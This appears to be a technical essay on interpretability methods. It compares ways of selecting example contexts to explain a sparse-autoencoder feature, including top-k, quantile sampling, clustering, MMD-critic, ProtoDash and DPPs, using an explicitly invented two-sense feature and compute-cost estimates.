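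The exception, *TraNCE* (Akpudo, Gao and colleagues, 2025), studies image-recognition networks. It trains an autoencoder on one layer's activations for photographs of a single class, such as Chihuahuas, to get 32 directions, which it calls concepts. For each concept, it shows five prototypes that MMD-critic selects from the training photographs, with a heatmap over each.

The evaluation can't show whether these five are better than the five with the highest activation. Its main score measures how well the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations reproduces the network's predictions, and the choice of photographs to display doesn't affect that score. The prototypes also come from one class at a time, so if a Chihuahua direction also responded to muffins, no muffin could appear among them.

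Other papers use related selection methods, but not to choose inputs that explain a feature. *Dropout Strikes Back* (2020) uses a DPP to choose a varied set of neurons. *KITE* (2025) selects relevant and varied examples for a language model's prompt, and *Diversity Measurement and Subset Selection for Instruction Tuning Datasets* (2024) uses a DPP with quality scores to select training data. *DIVINE* (2021) adds a diversity score, which can be MMD, to the influence of training examples. Replacing influence with activation would turn this into a method for choosing which examples to display for a feature.

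### An artificial feature

Without published comparisons, a calculation can still show what each formula does when the senses are known in advance. The example below is an invented feature that is active on 1,000 contexts, and its figures are calculated from the formulas rather than measured in an experiment.

| Kind of context | Number | Activation | Average similarity to all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
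| Sense A | 900 | 10 | 0.7202 |
| Sense B | 80 | 4 | 0.0642 |
| Outliers | 20 | 1 | 0.001 |

Every context has a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.8 to other contexts of the same sense and 0 to everything else. Each outlier has a similarity of 0 to all other contexts. The average similarity for a context of sense A, for example, is (1 + 899 × 0.8) / 1,000.

A good display of ten contexts would reveal both senses and give some idea of how much more common A is.

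### Sampling by activation

The 900 strongest contexts, including the top ten, all belong to sense A. Several recent studies mix strong and weaker examples, which would help here to varying degrees.

*SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) uses the five strongest contexts and five random ones. The strongest were often so alike that the model writing the descriptions focused on their literal wording. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a system for finding faulty feature descriptions, takes five examples from each quartile of activation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does the same, and also includes up to ten of the strongest examples. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, combines the strongest examples with others drawn with probability proportional to activation.

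| Sampling rule | Contexts shown | Chance of including B |
|---|---|---|
| Ten strongest | 10 | 0% |
| Ten drawn in proportion to activation | 10 | just under 30% |
| Five strongest and five random | 10 | 34% |
| Ten random | 10 | 57% |
| One from each decile | 10 | 80% |
| Five from each quartile | 20 | 86% |
| Ten strongest and five from each quartile | 30 | 86% |
| Forty random | 40 | 97% |

The decile rule does well partly by luck. The 100 weakest contexts happen to be the 80 B's and the 20 outliers, so the one pick from the bottom decile has an 80% chance of being a B. The bottom quartile also contains 150 A's, but five picks from it are enough to make up for that. Dividing activations from 0 to 10 into four bands of equal width would do even better, because B would have a band to itself and couldn't be missed.

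Drawing in proportion to activation is worse than drawing at random, because it reduces B's share from 8% to 3.4%.

Even when B is among the examples, a description that leaves it out may score only slightly lower. *SAEBench* tests descriptions on two of the strongest sequences, two drawn in proportion to activation and ten random ones. The random ones would mostly be inactive, and the other four would include a B only about 7% of the time. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses up to 50 activating examples from across the quartiles, of which about four would be B's and one an outlier. A description that names only A would still fit the other 45 and, if it also ruled out every inactive example, would score about 0.95 out of 1.

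### Clustering

K-means can separate the senses without using activation. With two clusters, the best solution puts the 900 A's in one and the 80 B's and 20 outliers in the other. If the display shows the five strongest contexts from each cluster, it contains five A's and five B's.

With three clusters, the outliers form their own group. With five, the number that PRISM uses, the best solution has one cluster of A's, one of B's and three of outliers, because each split of the outliers reduces the total squared distance by 1, while splitting the A's reduces it by only 0.2. A language model asked to describe the five clusters would have to find a theme in three sets of unrelated texts.

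None of these rules can show the second sense if the pool contains only A's. PRISM's pool is the top 1% of the text collection. If these 1,000 contexts were the whole collection, the pool would be ten A's. If the collection also had 99,000 texts on which the feature was inactive, the pool would include all 1,000 contexts. The same cutoff can therefore exclude a weak sense of a neuron that is active on every text but include a weak sense of an SAE feature that is rarely active.

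### Prototypes and criticisms

MMD-critic chooses five A's before its first B. Adding a B as the sixth prototype gives a score J of 0.611, compared with 0.607 for another A and 0.590 for an outlier. The next four choices are A's, so the ten prototypes are nine A's and one B.

Weighting the data by activation delays the first B to the fifteenth prototype, too late for a display of ten.

ProtoDash finds B sooner, because it chooses the candidate with the highest gradient, and each A it adds makes another A less useful.

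| Already chosen | Gradient for another A | Gradient for a B | Gradient for an outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | **0.720** | 0.064 | 0.001 |
| One A | **0.144** | 0.064 | 0.001 |
| Two A's | **0.080** | 0.064 | 0.001 |
| Three A's | 0.055 | **0.064** | 0.001 |

After the fourth choice, each A has a weight of 0.277 and the B has 0.064. The B therefore has about 7% of the total weight, close to the 8% of contexts that are Bs. From these four examples and their weights, a reader could learn most of what there is to know about this feature. If we weight the data by activation, ProtoDash doesn't pick a B until its eighth choice.

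Either method can miss a smaller sense. Suppose we keep the 20 outliers and replace some of the B's with A's. ProtoDash's ten prototypes include a B if at least 26 B's remain, while MMD-critic's ten include one only if more than 40 remain.

MMD-critic can also use some of the ten places for criticisms. If it chooses five prototypes, all A's, the witness function is −0.080 for each remaining A, 0.064 for a B and 0.001 for an outlier. It is negative for the A's because their average similarity is 0.8 to the prototypes but only 0.72 to the data.

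The published rule, which Jitkrittum writes out in his slides, uses the absolute value of the witness, so the first criticism is a sixth A, which looks like the prototypes. The log-determinant then heavily penalizes choosing a second A, so the next criticism is a B, and the last three are outliers. Without the log-determinant, all five criticisms would be A's.

Keeping the sign of the witness would make B the first criticism, followed by four outliers. In either case, the reader sees one B next to several outliers and can't tell that the B represents 80 contexts while each outlier represents only itself. Printing the witness values would help, since the value for B is 64 times as large as the value for an outlier.

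A mixture like this is normal for criticisms. *MARGIN* (2017), which finds prototypes and criticisms together by another method, notes that criticisms often include borderline cases, outliers and examples from thinly sampled regions. A B is an example from a thinly sampled region. A reader puzzled by a criticism could look up its nearest neighbours. A B has 79 neighbours with a similarity of 0.8, while an outlier has none.

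### Determinants and coverage

DPP results depend heavily on how we measure quality and on whether we draw a set at random or search for the best one. The table shows the contents of a ten-place display, averaged over draws when the set is random.

| Selection rule | A's | B's | Outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable DPP set, equal quality | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 8 to 10 |
| Random DPP draw, equal quality | 7.9 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
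| Greedy DPP, quality = activation | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy DPP, quality = square root of activation | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Greedy DPP, quality = typicality | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Facility location | 1 | 1 | 8 |

With equal quality, two contexts of the same sense reduce the determinant from 1 to 0.36, while an outlier doesn't reduce it. The most probable sets therefore have at least eight outliers, but only about four random draws in a billion have that many. About 87% of random draws include a B, compared with 57% when we choose ten contexts uniformly at random.

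Using activation as quality removes the outliers but also hides B. Greedy search picks the context with the highest score, which is its squared quality times the part of its vector that the chosen examples can't reproduce. For each A context, that part never falls below 0.2, so the score never falls below 100 × 0.2 = 20. Each B context starts at only 4² = 16, so greedy search would choose all 900 A contexts before any B context.

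With the square root of activation as quality, the second example chosen is a B, which scores 4 against 10 × 0.36 = 3.6 for an A. If B's activation were 3.5, it would come third, and if it were below about 2.2, no B would appear in the first ten. The number of B's makes no difference, so a single odd context with an activation of 4 would also come second.

Using typicality as the quality score fails for a different reason. It excludes outliers well, but it also gives B a much lower score than A. Even taking the square root of typicality doesn't help.

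Facility location picks an A and then a B, since a B improves the coverage of 80 contexts. After that, another A improves only its own coverage, by 0.2, while an outlier improves its own by 1, so the remaining eight places go to outliers. The counts beside the examples would be 900 for the A, 80 for the B and 1 for each outlier, so a reader could easily ignore the last eight. A researcher could also stop once the improvement falls below a minimum such as 2, leaving only the A and the B.

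*Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) balances a display in another way, by drawing 1,000 random sets of images and keeping the one that best expresses several known groups of directions about equally. If we used this method to balance A and B, the best of 1,000 random sets of ten would almost always have at least four B's. But the method requires a direction for each sense, and someone looking for an unknown sense doesn't have a direction for it.

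### Overlapping activations

So far, every A has activated the feature more strongly than any B. The activations of real senses may overlap, but B would reach the top ten only if they overlapped a great deal.

Suppose that each sense's activations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 and that A's average is 10. The table shows the approximate chance that the ten strongest contexts, leaving out the outliers, include a B.

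| B's average activation | Chance that a random B beats a random A | Chance of a B in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14% | 0.6% |
| 9 | 36% | 19% |
| 10 | 50% | 57.5% |

If the two senses have average activations of 7 and 10, a histogram might show no gap between them, yet the top ten would include an example of sense B in only about one in 160 features. The highest activations come from the upper ends of the two curves, where a small difference between the averages has a much larger effect than in the middle.

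Decile sampling also loses its advantage as the senses overlap. When the two senses have equal average activations, examples of B are spread across all the deciles, and the chance of including one falls from 80% to about 57%, the same as for random sampling. The rules that use only similarity, and not activations, give the same results as before.

### Outliers with high activations

Now suppose the 20 outliers have an activation of 12 instead of 1, while the A's and B's keep their activations. The top ten examples are then all outliers. A reader would see ten unrelated texts and might conclude that the feature has no meaning, although 98% of its contexts belong to one of two clear senses.

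Greedy DPP selection also shows ten outliers, whether quality is activation or its square root. The outliers have the highest quality, and selecting one does not make another less valuable. Square-root quality gave a good display before, but this result shows that it is not a safe choice in general.

Clustering can fail too. With two clusters, the B's still share a cluster with the outliers, and its five strongest contexts are now outliers, so showing the strongest examples from each cluster would miss B. Showing the examples nearest each cluster's centre would find B, because a B's average similarity to the cluster is 0.642 and an outlier's is only 0.01.

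MMD-critic and ProtoDash are unaffected if every context counts equally. Decile sampling still has an 80% chance of including a B, because the lowest decile now contains the 80 B's and 20 A's.

### How a similarity measure can invent senses

The calculations assume a similarity measure that separates A from B and nothing else. A text embedding may not do this, because it mostly reflects a passage's subject.

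Kim and colleagues' DECODE study describes two SAE features in Gemma-2-9B that are both active on tokens starting with "sta". Passages containing "stadium", "starch" and "statute" would be far apart in most embeddings, although they activate such a feature for the same reason.

Suppose that the 900 contexts of sense A cover ten subjects, with 90 contexts each. Let the similarity be 0.8 within a subject and 0 between subjects, and leave B as it was. The average similarity to the data is now 0.0722 for an A and 0.0642 for a B. MMD-critic, ProtoDash and facility location would all choose one A from each subject and then pick a B eleventh. A display with ten places would therefore show ten examples of sense A that look like ten different senses, and would omit B, the feature's only other sense.

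K-means can also fail when there are fewer subjects. If A covers three subjects of 300 contexts each, k-means needs four clusters to separate B from A. With two or three clusters, it groups the B's with some of the A's, and the strongest examples from that cluster are all A's. MMD-critic and ProtoDash do better here, choosing one A from each subject and then a B.

Highlighting the active tokens makes invented senses easier to spot, since a reader might notice "sta" in all ten passages. A similarity measure that uses only the words around the active token should also help, but it could miss a feature that depends on the subject of the whole passage.

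The problem also affects images. Nguyen and colleagues found neurons that were active on varied objects, and one of their suggestions is that such a neuron detects curved lines. If so, a measure based on recognising objects would divide one sense into many.

*What Makes a Good Example?* (2026) tests whether the choice of image network changes which examples look typical or varied. It selects examples using the representations of two networks, one built from local image features and one that compares distant parts of an image. The same comparison would be useful for a feature display, because groups that appear under only one similarity measure may be a product of that measure.

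### How a similarity measure can hide senses

A feature might respond to dates and to surnames, both mostly in bibliographies. Embeddings of the whole passages would place the two senses close together because the passages are so alike.

Suppose the similarity between an A and a B is also 0.8. The two senses now form one group of 980 contexts. The similarity measure gives MMD-critic and ProtoDash no basis for favoring either sense, so their choices depend on how they break ties. If they break ties at random, ten prototypes include a B 57.5% of the time, only slightly more often than ten random contexts do. No selection rule that relies on this measure can do better.

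Ten similar bibliographies may also make a reader more confident than ten random passages would, because the feature then appears to have one meaning.

### Similarity from the model's own activations

The activations of the model being explained can replace a separate embedding. They contain what the model has computed about each token, including details that a passage embedding may omit. But they also contain the feature itself, which makes strongly activating contexts look alike.

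Suppose that an SAE feature's contribution to x, the list of activations at one layer, has a length equal to the feature's activation. Suppose also that the rest of x has length 10 and has nothing in common with the feature's direction or with the rest of any other context. Two A's then have a cosine similarity of

(10 × 10) / (10² + 10²) = 0.5

The same calculation gives 0.14 for two B's and 0.26 for an A and a B. The measure makes A's look like a coherent group and B's look like outliers, although the contexts within each have nothing else in common. Subtracting the feature's own contribution from x before comparing contexts removes this effect.

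Another option is to compare examples by which other SAE features are active. *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection* (2026) uses SAE features to measure how representative and varied training examples are. *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) claims that SAE features measure diversity better than earlier methods do. Both papers select training data, not examples for explaining a feature, so their results don't show that this measure would separate a feature's senses. But the activations are easy to obtain, because anyone explaining an SAE feature has already run the SAE.

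### Similarity from circuits

Comparing contexts by what caused the activation should avoid some of these errors. If the feature responds to "sta" through the same earlier features in every passage, the passages count as similar whatever their subject. If it responds to dates and surnames through different earlier features, those contexts count as different even though both appear in a bibliography.

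Such a measure can still separate facets of one sense, such as a cat's face and legs. Finding inputs with similar activations is also different from finding the causes. *NeuCEPT* (2022), which presents a method for identifying the neurons that matter most to a model's decisions, suggests that inputs with the same pattern of activations may go through the same process in the model, but warns that distinguishing inputs by their activations does not reveal the model's mechanism.

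*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) chooses example images by how relevant a feature was to the model's output instead of by how active it was. These examples show what the feature affects, but like top-k examples, they can all come from one sense. Suppose that relevance is activation multiplied by effect per unit, and that a unit of activation has three times as much effect in B contexts as in A contexts. Each B then has a relevance of 12, compared with 10 for each A, so the top ten are all B's. The display would show sense B, which top-k missed, but omit sense A, which makes up 90% of the contexts.

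### Cost for millions of features

Comparing text embeddings for similarity takes little compute. A feature with 1,000 contexts has 499,500 pairs. If each embedding has 768 numbers, comparing all the pairs takes about 770 million additions and multiplications. A processor that performs 10 trillion of these operations a second could do this for a million features in under a minute and a half, not counting the time to load the data.

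The embeddings take longer to compute, but features can share them. Each passage that Neuronpedia searches, for instance, needs only one embedding, no matter how many features are active on it.

Choosing the examples adds little computation if the method is efficient. According to the formulas in an appendix by Gurumoorthy and colleagues, ProtoDash takes on the order of 1.1 million steps to choose ten of 1,000 contexts, including a million to compute average similarities. ProtoGreedy takes about 11 million. *Dropout Strikes Back* reports that the number of steps in a DPP draw grows with the cube of the number of items, which comes to about a billion steps for 1,000 contexts, although faster methods exist.

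These figures assume 1,000 contexts per feature. For a much more active feature, a random sample of 1,000 contexts would limit the work but have a 37% chance of missing a sense that accounts for 0.1% of the feature's contexts.

Describing the groups takes far more computing time than finding them. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* reports about nine minutes per feature on one high-end graphics processor, including sampling, clustering and the five descriptions. At that rate, a million features would take 17 years on one processor, or about six days on 1,000. Generating the texts used to test the descriptions takes roughly another three minutes per feature.

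Using the model's own activations requires more storage. Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 numbers per token at each layer, so saving one layer for 100 million tokens takes about 720 gigabytes at two bytes per number. It may be more practical to save activations only for the tokens on which the chosen features are active, or to recompute them when needed.

Comparisons based on circuits take the most computation, because the results for one feature can't be reused for another. Each feature needs its own attribution for each context, usually calculated by working backwards through the model. A million features with 1,000 contexts each would need a billion calculations, which would take one processor about 116 days at 100 a second.

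Comparing features with each other is a separate problem. In their DECODE study, Kim and colleagues report that SAEs typically have between 16,384 and 262,144 features, and they consider checking every pair intractable. The processor above could compute similarities for the largest SAE's roughly 34 billion pairs in less than half a minute, but no one could read all those pairs. The researchers therefore have people label a small number of typical and uncertain cases, then train a classifier to label the rest.

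A similar division of labour would work for choosing examples. Researchers could use text embeddings for every feature and circuit comparisons only for features that seem to have several senses. They would also have to compare circuits for a random sample of the features that seem to have only one sense, to find senses that the embeddings miss.
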